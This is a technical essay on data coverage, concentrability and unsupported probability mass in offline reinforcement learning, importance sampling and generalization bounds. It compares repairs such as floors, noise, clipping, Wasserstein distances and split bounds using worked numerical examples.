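In offline reinforcement learning, each record in the fixed dataset holds a state s, an action a, the reward and the next state. Theorems about offline learners bound how far the learned policy can fall short of a better one. Most of these bounds contain the ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. For logged bandits, the ratio involved only action probabilities because the contexts did not depend on the policy. Here the actions determine which states come next, so a policy can reach a state missing from the data even if it takes only actions that appear there.

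### From an average error on the data to an error in value

The occupancy distribution of a policy π describes where it spends its time, with later steps discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γ^t × (probability that π is in s and takes a at step t).

Let μ(s, a) be the distribution that produced the states and actions in the data. The concentrability coefficient C^π is the largest value of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states and actions.

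Suppose the learner has fitted a function f(s, a) to estimate the future reward under π. Its Bellman error e(s, a) is f(s, a) minus the sum of the expected reward and γ times the expected value of f at the next state and action. If f were exact, e would be 0 everywhere. When we add up the discounted Bellman errors along a run, all the f terms cancel except the one at the start, which leaves

estimated value − true value = (1/(1 − γ)) × E_{d^π}[e].

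This identity contains no ratio, but its average is over the states that π visits, and the learner can only fit f on the data. Changing from one average to the other brings in the coefficient:

E_{d^π}|e| = E_μ[(d^π/μ) |e|] ≤ C^π E_μ|e|.

The equality requires d^π to be absolutely continuous with respect to μ. If it is, the error in value is at most C^π/(1 − γ) times the average absolute error on the data. Regression usually controls the squared error, and the bound is then √C^π/(1 − γ) times the root mean square error.

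For example, a warehouse robot might start each run at a junction, where it can choose a corridor or a ramp. The corridor leads to a shelf, where the robot earns 100. The ramp leads to a loading dock, where it falls off the edge and loses 1,000,000. Either way, the run ends. During recording, a worker caught every robot that reached the dock and carried it back, so the data contain both actions at the junction but no record that starts at the dock. The fitted function extrapolates from the shelf and gives the dock a value of 110.

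With γ = 0.9, the learner estimates the ramp's value at 99 and the corridor's at 90, so it chooses the ramp, whose true value is −900,000. The Bellman error is 0 on every record. The dock makes up 0.09 of the ramp policy's occupancy but never appears in the data, so C^π is infinite and the bound is infinity times zero.

If one record in a million came from the dock and did not affect the fit, C^π would be 90,000. The average error on the data would be about 1, which is small compared with rewards of 100. Multiplying that error by 90,000 and by 1/(1 − γ) gives 900,099, exactly the error in the ramp's value.

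### Coverage of every policy

A learner that searches for the best policy might end up with any of the candidates, so the early theorems assumed that the data cover them all. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, study a method that alternates two steps. It computes improved values at sampled states from its current estimates, then fits a function to the results. They assume explicitly that the distribution of states after any number of steps, under any sequence of policies, is absolutely continuous with respect to the sampling distribution. With C a discounted average of the largest ratios at each step, the final policy's loss is at most

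(2γ/(1 − γ)²) × C^(1/p) × (the worst fitting error in a single round),

plus a term that shrinks with more samples and rounds. Here p is the power used to average the errors. For γ = 0.99, p = 2 and C = 100, the multiplier is 198,000, so even a finite coefficient can leave the bound vacuous.

Munos and Szepesvári remark that their condition holds trivially when the number of states is finite, which is true only if the sampling distribution gives every reachable state positive probability. They can ensure this because they assume a simulator that can start from any state, but someone with a fixed log can't choose the sampling distribution.

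Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest density ratio at any step under any policy, and prove that a number of samples proportional to it is enough. They regard a dataset that misses important states as a trivial failure, and ask whether well-chosen data could always avoid the problem. Their counterexample is a tree. Suppose a policy makes 30 choices between two actions, and each of the 2³⁰ possible sequences leads to its own leaf. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, but any dataset must give some leaf a share of at most one in 1.07 billion. The largest ratio is therefore at least 1.07 billion for every possible dataset, and no algorithm can reliably find the best leaf without at least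 on the order of a billion samples.

Good coverage isn't sufficient either. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed problems with two actions, a coefficient of at most 16 and two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. On these problems, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which confirms a conjecture of Chen and Jiang. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these make different environments hard to tell apart. A related lower bound holds even when the data come from real policies.

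Positive results therefore add assumptions about the functions the learner can represent. The usual one is Bellman-completeness, which requires that one round of value updates turns any candidate function into another candidate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that earlier work had relaxed either this assumption or the requirement that the data cover every policy, but never both.

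Weakening the coverage condition itself can make learning impossible. One weaker condition requires only that the data vary in every direction of a chosen set of numerical features. Foster and colleagues describe an earlier construction with just two states that meets this condition, yet no amount of data identifies the best policy.

### Coverage of one good policy

Requiring the data to cover every policy can also be needlessly strict. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, a good one that appears often in the data and a bad one that never appears. A good policy should be easy to find, but the bad action makes the coefficient over all policies infinite.

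In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) require only that the data cover the best policy, whose concentrability coefficient they call C*. If that policy produced the data, C* is 1. In the warehouse, the best policy takes the corridor, so C* can be finite even though the data contain nothing from the dock.

As the robot on the ramp shows, a learner that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates can choose badly even when C* is finite. This can happen even if every action appears in the data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action always gives a reward of 0.5 and appears 1,000 times. Another gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and appears once, with a reward of 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will pick the second, whose expected reward is only 0.25.

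Pessimism corrects this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the number of records N(a) grows. For actions without states, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

√(ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a))),

where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the permitted probability of error. With two actions and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.055 for the action with 1,000 records and 1.73 for the action with one. Their scores become 0.445 and −0.73, so the learner chooses correctly. An action with no records gets an estimated reward of 0 and a penalty of 1, which puts it below any reward that is possible.

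With states, the learner subtracts a similar penalty in every round of value updates. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the resulting estimate is below the true value for every policy. The argument is then short:

true value of the chosen policy
≥ pessimistic estimate for the chosen policy
≥ pessimistic estimate for the good policy
≥ true value of the good policy − its total penalties, counted twice.

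The published proof adds a small term for stopping after finitely many rounds. The middle step holds because the learner picks the policy with the highest estimate. Coverage matters only in the last step, which involves just the states and actions that the good policy visits, so penalties elsewhere can be arbitrarily large.

Since each penalty falls with the square root of the number of records, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

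√(S C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N)),

ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states and N the number of records. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all algorithms, of order √(S (C* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ N)) when C* is not close to 1. With N fixed and C* growing, this rises until it reaches the order of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). Without coverage of a good policy, then, no algorithm can guarantee a good result in every such problem.

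The good policy in the argument need not be the best one. If the best policy depends on states outside the data, the learner still does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. Rashidinejad and colleagues add that the condition can fail on a few states and actions, provided the guarantee includes an extra, finite loss. This loss depends on the unsupported mass, which here is the share of the good policy's occupancy that falls on those states and actions.

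### Catastrophes outside the data

In the warehouse, a pessimistic learner assigns the dock a very low value and takes the corridor. It does not need an accurate estimate of how bad the dock is, because any value below 100 is low enough. This is easier than the bandit example in which a new policy lost 1,000,000 in 1% of decisions. The unlogged action was rare in that example, so the evaluation of the policy depended on how large a loss the engineer assumed.

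The guarantee compares average values, so it does not ensure that the learned policy stays within the data or never causes a catastrophe. If the best policy that the data cover causes a catastrophe once every 10,000 runs, the learned policy may do so too.

Pessimism protects least against a consequence that is missing from the data when the action that causes it is common there. Suppose the robot in the corridor hits a person with probability 0.0001, at a loss of 1,000,000, and the corridor policy produced the data. Coverage is then perfect, with C* = 1, but there is still a 37% chance that 10,000 records contain no collision. If they contain none, the learner's estimate of the dynamics omits the collision, as the learned world model did.

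The theorem remains true because its penalty is proportional to the range of possible values. With 10,000 records and a range of 1,000,000, the penalty is about 17,300. That covers the missing expected loss of 100, but it is also much larger than any ordinary difference between two routes. An engineer who takes the range from the records would use about 100, and the penalty would be 1.7, far too small to cover the missing loss. As with the simulation lemma, a valid guarantee depends on a number that isn't in the data.

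The theorem also assumes that the environment has not changed since the data were recorded. If someone moves a barrier so that the corridor now leads to the dock, the penalty on the corridor stays small, and the robot drives off the edge.

### Ratios that grow with the horizon

Occupancy ratios compare visits to single states and actions. The ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step, and it can become useless even if every step has full support.

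Suppose the old policy chooses "heads" with probability 0.5 at each step and the new one chooses it with probability 0.55. The ratio at each step is 1.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails. Under the old policy, the squared ratio averages (1.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 1.01, so after n independent steps the variance of the weight, which is the product of the ratios, is 1.01ⁿ − 1.

| Steps | Variance of the weight | Weight of a run with half heads | KL(new‖old) in nats | Total variation |
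|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.0066 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 50 | 0.9999995 |

The weights average 1 for every length, but almost all the runs in a long log have weights near 0. The average of 1 comes from runs with so many heads that the old policy hardly ever produces them.

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads over an infinite run converges to 0.5 under the old policy and to 0.55 under the new one. The event "the share of heads converges to 0.55" therefore has probability 1 under the new policy and 0 under the old one, so the two distributions are mutually singular. The unsupported mass is 1, although no single step has a ratio above 1.1. Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem gives the exact boundary for independent steps. If the new policy's probability of heads at step t is 0.5 + δ_t, with δ_t staying well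 below 0.5, the new distribution over infinite runs is absolutely continuous with respect to the old one when the sum of δ_t² is finite, and singular to it otherwise. The sum is finite for δ_t = 0.05/t but infinite for δ_t = 0.05/√t.

Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step helps if later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. In the coin example with a reward of 1 at every step, the estimate of the discounted total has finite variance if γ² × 1.01 is below 1, which requires γ below about 0.995, so the variance is finite at γ = 0.99 but infinite at γ = 0.999.

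Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, replace the product of action ratios with the ratio of state occupancies, multiplied by the action ratio at the present step. In their example, the states form a circle. The old policy moves clockwise with probability ρ, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability. With ρ = 0.55, the product for a 1,000-step run has a variance of about 10¹⁷. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and the new weight is the ratio for a single action, either 1.22 or 0.82, for a run of any length.

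This works because the average reward depends only on how often the policy visits each state and action. The same method can answer a question about the order of events, such as how often three near-misses occur in a row, only if the state includes the recent history.

State ratios are still infinite at states that only the new policy visits, such as the loading dock. The theorems of Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the old policy visits every state with positive probability. The ratios also have to be estimated from data, by searching for weights that balance the flow of visits into and out of each state.

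For short runs, weighting by state ratios can give a higher variance than weighting whole runs, even when the ratios are exact. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, construct a two-step problem where the variance is 0.32 with state ratios and 0.23 with whole-run weights. This can happen because, although the state ratios vary less at each step, the weighted rewards at different steps can be more strongly correlated. For long runs, the paper gives conditions under which the variance grows only polynomially with the horizon for state ratios, but exponentially for whole-run weights.

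### Coverage in language models

Developers of language models face a coverage question when they train a model further, since reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the model produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. For a data distribution π_D and a model π̂, it is

Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from π_D, that π_D(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

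They prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, succeeds if and only if coverage is good. If a correct answer has probability 0.1 in the data but only 0.001 under the model, 100 draws from the model have a 10% chance of containing it, and 3,000 draws have a 95% chance.

KL(π_D‖π̂) is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and it bounds the profile:

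Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N above e.

The KL divergence of a whole response usually grows with its length, so this bound can be very weak. With a divergence of 2.5 nats, bringing the bound down to 10% takes about 200 billion draws. The actual coverage profile can be much better than the bound. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile did not. For large N, the profile also predicted the success of best-of-N sampling better than KL did. In some runs, coverage got worse during training even as the divergence kept falling.

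The paper's simplest example is a yes-or-no outcome whose probability the model sets to its observed frequency. If the data contain no "yes", the model gives "yes" probability zero. This can happen however much data there is, so the expected KL divergence is infinite. The coverage profile is still at most the true probability of "yes", because the ratio is infinite only on that outcome. If "yes" is a catastrophe with probability 0.0001, the profile is at most 0.0001 for every N.

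Chen and colleagues describe this as writing off the missing mass, and their main theorem extends the idea to general models. Maximum likelihood training can achieve good coverage even when the divergence is very large. Writing off a little mass is reasonable if the goal is to find a correct answer, since missing 0.0001 of the good responses hardly matters, but not if someone needs to know the probability of a rare disaster that is part of the missing mass. The profile is also hard to check because it depends on the true probabilities of the data distribution. These are available when the data come from another model whose probabilities are accessible, but not when people wrote the text.

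### Exact parameters and PAC-Bayes bounds

Infinite divergences also appear in bounds on how well a trained model will do on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", compare a model's loss on its training data with its expected loss on new data. Before seeing the data, someone chooses a distribution Q over the model's parameters, called the prior. Let P be the distribution of the learner's output given the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, a measure of the gap between the two losses is at most

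(KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) + a further term) / n,

where n is the number of training examples.

Suppose the prior over a single parameter is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner's output is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The divergence is ln(1/σ) + σ²/2. At σ = 0.01 it is 4.6 nats, and each further tenfold reduction in σ adds 2.3. A learner that always outputs exactly 1 puts all its probability on a single point, where the prior has none, so the unsupported mass is 1 and the divergence is infinite.

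Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, show that changing the prior may not make a PAC-Bayes bound finite. Their learner estimates the mean of normally distributed data by the sample average, and its loss is the squared error, capped at 1. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many points, and the sample average lands on one of them with probability 0. The bound is therefore infinite for every prior, even though the sample average is a good estimate.

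Their alternative divides the n examples into blocks of m. For each block, it asks how the output is distributed when that block is known and the rest of the data are still random. In the example this distribution is normal with variance (n − m)/n², so the learner's exact output no longer causes an infinite divergence. With a suitable prior, the average divergence for one block is m/(2(n − m)), and the expected gap between the two losses is at most

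½ √(1/(2(n − m))).

For 100 examples, the bound is 0.036 with blocks of one and 0.05 with blocks of 50. With a single block of 100, nothing remains random and the bound is infinite again.

Computing the divergences in the finite bound requires some knowledge of the data distribution, in this case that the data are normal with variance 1. The bound also limits only the average gap over all possible training sets, not the gap for the one training set a user has. This is why its name has MAC, for "mean approximately correct", in place of PAC.

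Frey and colleagues prove that no comparable high-probability version exists in general. They construct a learner that overfits badly on a few rare training sets and has zero loss on all the others. The average bound shrinks like 1/√n, but a bound with the usual logarithmic dependence on 1/δ cannot shrink faster than about 1/ln n. If the measure of the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality turns the average bound into a high-probability one, but it divides the bound by δ, which makes it 100 times larger at 99% confidence.

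## Repairs compared: removing the zeros, capping the weights or changing the distance

Frey and colleagues avoided an infinite bound by changing which distributions the divergence compares. More general repairs remove the model's zeros, cap the likelihood ratios, use another distance, or bound the uncovered outcomes separately. The two-outcome world, where a catastrophe has probability 0.0001 and causes a loss of 1,000,000, is a convenient test for all of them. The true expected loss is 100, but under the model it is 0.

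### Mixing in a floor

The most direct repair replaces Q with a mixture

Q_ε = (1 − ε) Q + ε U,

where U is a broad distribution and ε is small. Since Q_ε(x) is never below ε U(x), each weight P(x)/Q_ε(x) is at most P(x)/(ε U(x)). If P is never more than B times U, every weight is at most B/ε. Taking logarithms and averaging under P gives

KL(P‖Q_ε) ≤ KL(P‖U) + ln(1/ε).

Let U give each of the two outcomes probability ½, and let ε be 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the catastrophe gets a floor of 10⁻⁶. The bounds are then about a million for the largest weight and 13.8 nats for the divergence, while the actual values are 100 and 0.00036 nats. The KL bound is loose because it uses the floor even for the ordinary day, which already has positive probability under Q. If we use Q_ε ≥ (1 − ε) Q for that outcome instead, ln(1/ε) multiplies only the unsupported mass and adds 0.0013 nats to the bound rather than 13.

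A floor does not correct the model's own prediction. With a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁶, the model's expected loss is 1, still a hundred times too small. Reweighting corrects this, but calculating the weight of 100 requires the true probability, and anyone who knows that can multiply it by the loss of 1,000,000 to get the expected loss without sampling. Reweighting is more useful when engineers know the probability of each input but not which inputs cause a disaster. For instance, they may know how often each combination of wind and traffic occurs but not which combinations bring down the bridge.

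A floor leaves an unlisted catastrophe at probability 0, because U also gives it probability 0. Adding a little probability to every bin has the same limitation.

### How many samples a floor requires

With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the catastrophe appears on average once in a million samples. There is a 37% chance that a million samples include no catastrophe, in which case the estimate is 0. Each catastrophe in the sample adds 100 to the estimate. Its standard deviation is therefore 100, as large as the answer. Reducing that to 10 takes 100 million samples, compared with one million if they are drawn from P.

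*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that if P ≪ Q, about e^KL(P‖Q) samples are both necessary and sufficient for reweighting. This holds when the log weight of outcomes drawn from P stays close to its average, KL(P‖Q). A typical outcome of P then has a weight of about e^KL(P‖Q), so it is that many times rarer under Q. With far fewer samples, even the average weight will probably fall short of 1.

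Applied carelessly to the floor, the rule gives e^0.00036, or about one sample. That is enough to estimate the average weight, because a single ordinary day has weight 0.9999, but not the expected loss, because the catastrophe's log-weight of 4.6 is far from the average. The theorem's error bound includes a term for such deviations, equal to twice the square root of their probability, times the root mean square loss. Here that term is 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200, which is twice the true answer. It disappears only above 10,000 samples, so the theorem allows an error that large for smaller samples.

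For a rare event A, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace P with P_A, which is P conditional on A. In the example, P_A gives the catastrophe probability 1, so KL(P_A‖Q_ε) is ln(1/10⁻⁶), or 13.8 nats, and the required sample size is about e^13.8, or one million. For a single outcome with floor q, the required sample size is about 1/q, whatever its true probability.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, turn this into an exact condition. As the number of samples n grows and the problem changes with it, the estimate divided by the true probability converges to 1 if and only if P_A(x)/(n Q(x)) tends to 0 for outcomes x drawn from P_A. In the example this ratio is 1/(nq), so nq, the expected number of sampled catastrophes, must grow without limit. They also show that a sampler does worse than plain sampling from P if it makes the event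 far rarer than P does. The floor of 10⁻⁶ does this, because it is a hundredth of the true probability. When the event contains many outcomes, sampling it often may still not be enough, because the sampler may mostly produce outcomes that are unlikely under P.

At the other extreme, a sampler could produce only catastrophes. Each would have weight 0.0001, so a single sample would give 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, the exact answer. KL(P‖Q) is infinite because this sampler never produces ordinary days, but those days have no loss, so leaving them out doesn't affect the estimate. The overall divergence is a poor guide to a sampler's accuracy when the loss comes from a rare event. It is infinite for this sampler, but only 0.00036 for one whose estimate is 0 nine times out of ten after 100,000 draws.

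Beh and colleagues study a less extreme version, where a normal variable must exceed a high threshold. They choose the normal sampler with the smallest divergence from P_A. As the threshold rises, that divergence tends to ½ ln(2π/e), or 0.42 nats, so the sample size no longer has to grow in proportion to the event's rarity. But they suspect that plain sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough samples, because their sampler's weights have heavy tails. Building the sampler also requires knowing where the threshold is.

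The usual diagnostics miss the problem. There is a 99.9% chance that a thousand samples from the floored model are all ordinary days, in which case their estimated variance is 0. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it at some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however many samples an accurate estimate needs. They suggest checking the expected share of the largest weight in the total instead, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. For a thousand samples in the example, this share is about 0.0011, well below the threshold. They give a similar counterexample but expect the check to work in many natural problems. The effective sample size in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) is the number of samples divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. For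 a thousand equal weights it is 1,000, the maximum.

### Adding noise to continuous outcomes

When outcomes are points on a scale, noise can remove the zeros. If the ordinary day is at position 0 and the catastrophe is at position 1, adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to the outcomes of both P and Q gives both distributions positive density everywhere.

Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart have a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). KL divergence is also jointly convex, which means that mixing several pairs of distributions gives a divergence no larger than the average over the pairs. So for any coupling that draws X from P and Y from Q,

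KL(noisy P‖noisy Q) ≤ E[(X − Y)²] / (2σ²).

In the example, X and Y need to differ only with probability 0.0001, so the bound is 0.00005/σ². It equals 0.005 nats for σ = 0.1, 0.5 nats for σ = 0.01 and 50 nats for σ = 0.001, and the true values are within about 0.001 nats of these. The divergence is finite for every σ above 0, but its size depends mostly on the engineer's choice of σ.

The noise also doesn't help much with sampling. With σ = 0.01, a sample near position 1 would have to fall 100 standard deviations from the noisy model's centre, so in practice the reweighted estimate is still 0.

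Adding the same noise to two distributions never increases the divergence between them, so a small divergence after smoothing is not evidence that the original was small, or even finite.

*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) uses this repair to study classifiers. It estimates the divergence between the inputs of one class and those of all the others. If the input determines the label, the classes may have disjoint supports, which makes the divergence infinite. The estimates were stable for noise below about 10⁻³, and the paper uses 10⁻⁶. But if the supports are disjoint and some distance apart, the true smoothed divergence should rise about a million-fold as the noise falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The stability probably comes from the estimator, which compares distances between neighbouring samples and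 so hardly responds to noise much smaller than those distances. If so, the finite estimate mainly reflects how far apart the samples are.

### Capping the weights

Clipping, or truncation, replaces each weight w with min(w, M) for some cap M. For a nonnegative loss f, this lowers the average estimate by E_Q[(w − M) f], taken over the outcomes with w above M. It also lowers the variance, because the average squared weight is now at most M. The table shows the effect of several caps on the model with a floor of 10⁻⁶, where the catastrophe has weight 100 and the true answer is 100.

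| Cap on the weight | Average estimate | Root mean square error, 1 million samples | Root mean square error, 100 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no effect) | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 91 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A cap of 50 reduces the error somewhat with a million samples but makes it five times larger with 100 million, because more samples reduce the variance but not the bias that the cap introduces. Ionides (2008), who introduced truncated importance sampling, therefore lets the cap rise with the number of samples.

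*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) caps the product of weight and loss instead, and describes the same two extremes. With no cap, the estimate is unbiased but may have infinite variance, and with a cap of 0 it is always 0. When the model rules out the catastrophe, the estimate is 0 at every cap because the catastrophe never appears in the sample. A cap can only affect sampled outcomes, whose weights are all 0.9999.

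When P ≪ Q holds, capping the weights can give a better error bound. Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, compare the methods using I₂, the average squared weight under Q, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. For a loss of at most 1, capping at M gives a bias of order I₂/M and a variance of order I₂/n. They also prove that, for some distributions, the error with uncapped weights exceeds a quantity of order √(I₂/(δn)) with probability at least δ. Suitable capping replaces the 1/δ in this expression with ln(1/δ), which reduces that factor from 100 to 4.6 at 99% confidence. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, also prove that the weaker kind of bound is tight in certain settings, and propose new caps.

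Metelli and colleagues prefer a smooth cap, because a policy trained by gradient ascent needs an objective it can differentiate. They replace w with

w / (1 − λ + λw), which equals P(x) / ((1 − λ) Q(x) + λ P(x)).

This ratio can never exceed 1/λ. Its denominator is a mixture that, like the model with a floor, covers every outcome of P, but the samples still come from Q.

Their guarantee assumes P ≪ Q. Suppose someone overlooks this assumption and applies the formula to 10 billion samples from the model that rules out the catastrophe, with the worst loss set correctly at 1,000,000. At 99% confidence, the formula gives an error bound of about 65, but the actual error is 100.

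### Changing the distance

The error in expected loss is at most the worst loss times the total variation, which is exactly 100 in the example. If the catastrophe could cause a loss of a billion, the bound would be 100,000. Using the bound also requires knowing the total variation, which data without a catastrophe suggest is 0.

Wasserstein distance replaces the worst loss with a limit on how fast the loss can change. Suppose the loss f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two outcomes differ by at most L times the distance between them. For any coupling of X from P and Y from Q,

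|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ E|f(X) − f(Y)| ≤ L × E|X − Y|.

For the coupling with the smallest average distance, the right-hand side is L times the Wasserstein distance. If distance is measured on the loss scale used earlier, L is 1 and the bound is again 100. But that choice of distance is circular, because measuring the distance to the catastrophe requires knowing its loss.

Physical distances avoid the circularity but can make L infinite. Suppose a model predicts that a vehicle always stops 1 cm short of a cliff, but it actually stops 1 cm past the edge with probability 0.0001, causing a loss of 1,000,000. Correcting the model means moving 0.0001 of probability by 0.02 m, so the Wasserstein distance is only 0.000002 m. The loss jumps at the edge, so no finite L works and the bound puts no limit on the error. An engineer who has only measured losses on flat ground might assume that L is 1,000 per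 metre, and would then calculate that the error is at most 0.002 when it is 100. If the two stopping points were each 0.1 mm from the edge, the Wasserstein distance would be a hundred times smaller, but the error would still be 100.

A safety margin can make the bound usable. The engineer can define a more cautious loss g that is 1,000,000 past the edge and falls in a straight line to 0 at 1 cm before it. Since g is never below the real loss, its expected value is at least the real expected loss. g changes by at most 100,000,000 per metre, so its expected values under P and Q differ by at most 100,000,000 × 0.000002 = 200. Under the model, the vehicle always stops at least 1 cm short of the edge, so g is always 0 and the real expected loss is at most 200. This works only if the model keeps the vehicle outside the margin, and the engineer must still measure the Wasserstein distance on real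 stops that include the rare overshoots.

Some methods combine KL divergence with a Lipschitz limit. They start from a formula for KL as a maximum over functions φ:

KL(P‖Q) = the largest value of E_P[φ] − ln E_Q[e^φ].

Generative adversarial training uses similar formulas, in which φ is a discriminator, a function trained to tell real data from a model's output. If φ is 0 on the ordinary day and c on the catastrophe, the expression equals 0.0001 × c. Nothing limits c, so the divergence is infinite. If φ must be L-Lipschitz and the two outcomes are a distance of 1 apart, c can't exceed L, so the maximum is 0.0001 × L.

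Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study how the constrained divergence changes as the limit L increases. It is at most the ordinary KL divergence and at most L times the Wasserstein distance. In one of their examples, one distribution is uniform on four points and the other is uniform on those four and two more. With the four-point distribution as the first argument, KL is ln 1.5, or 0.405. The constrained value is 0.370 for L = 1 and agrees with KL to eight decimal places from L = 10.

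For two discrete distributions with disjoint supports, they prove that as L grows, the best discriminator's value rises to infinity at every point of the distribution on the left and stays bounded above on the other distribution. They suggest training a generative model with a small L at first, when its output hardly overlaps with the data, and raising L later. They have not tested whether this helps.

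A finite constrained divergence can be used to train a generator, but as a bound on expected loss it has the same limits as Wasserstein distance. The formula implies that E_P[f] is at most the constrained divergence plus ln E_Q[e^f] for any L-Lipschitz loss f. The loss in the example requires L = 1,000,000, and the bound is 100. At a cliff edge, where the loss jumps, no finite L is large enough.

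### Splitting the guarantee

The Lebesgue decomposition offers a bound that needs neither absolute continuity nor a smooth loss. With u for the unsupported mass, and P₁ and P₀ again for the parts of P that Q covers and rules out,

E_P[f] = (1 − u) E_{P₁}[f] + u E_{P₀}[f].

The covered part, (1 − u) E_{P₁}[f], is what reweighting estimates, so it equals E_Q[w f]. If the loss never exceeds M on the outcomes that Q rules out, the remaining part is at most uM. Therefore

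E_P[f] ≤ E_Q[w f] + u M.

In the example, this gives 0 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, which is again exactly right. Khan and colleagues use the same split to compute their range for a new policy.

Samples from Q can estimate only E_Q[w f]. They would be the same whether M were a million or a billion, and they can't be used to estimate u unless the true probabilities are already known. The evidence for uM therefore has to come from outside the model. For two known policies, as with logged data, an engineer can compute u directly. For a world model, the engineer can check whether the model allows the outcomes that really occur. If 30,000 independent real days contain no outcome that the model rules out, u is at most about 0.0001 with 95% confidence, so uM is at most about 100 when M is a million. Reducing that bound to 1 takes three million such days under unchanged conditions. If a ruled-out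 outcome does occur, the engineer can add it to the model, and u is then the probability of the outcomes still missing.

M may come from physical limits or from the value of everything at risk, and engineering can lower it. A net below the cliff that cuts the worst loss to 10,000 reduces uM from 100 to 1 without any change to the model. Someone who controls a policy can also bring u to 0 by restricting its actions, keeping the sampler's mask during training, or using a pessimistic imitator as the reference, but nobody can control the probabilities of the world this way.

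The split needs one adjustment when the model gives the catastrophe a tiny positive probability. Then u is 0, the bound is the full reweighted loss, and estimating that loss may take 10¹⁴ samples. Instead, choose a threshold K and treat every outcome with a weight above K as uncovered:

E_P[f] ≤ E_Q[w f, counting only outcomes with w ≤ K] + M × P(w > K).

If a model assigns the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹² and the threshold is 100, the catastrophe moves into the last term, which is again 100. The remaining weights are at most 100, so sampling can handle them. P(w > K) is essentially the coverage profile that Chen and colleagues use for language models. It also has to be estimated from evidence about P, because samples from Q almost never contain outcomes with weights above K.

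The split gives a vacuous bound when the model covers almost nothing. For a deterministic model of a continuous outcome, u is 1 and the bound is just M. Adding noise or widening the bins before applying the split can give such a model some coverage.

The table shows the result of each repair in the two-outcome world. The entries for noise and Wasserstein distance are calculated with the two outcomes 1 unit apart.

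| Repair | Result | What it assumes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10⁻⁶ | Weight 100, KL 0.00036; estimate 100 ± 100 after a million samples | The broad distribution contains the catastrophe, and its true probability is known | Outcomes nobody listed |
| Noise with σ = 0.01 | KL 0.5 nats; estimate still 0 in practice | Distances between outcomes mean something | The right noise scale |
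| Clipping, no floor | Estimate 0 at every cap | P ≪ Q, which is false here | The whole loss from the catastrophe |
| Total variation | Error at most 100 | A known worst loss | The total variation itself |
| Wasserstein distance | Error at most 100 | A loss with no cliffs and a known slope | The distance, if the data lack the catastrophe |
| Split bound | Expected loss at most 100 | A known worst loss on uncovered outcomes | The unsupported mass, without outside evidence |
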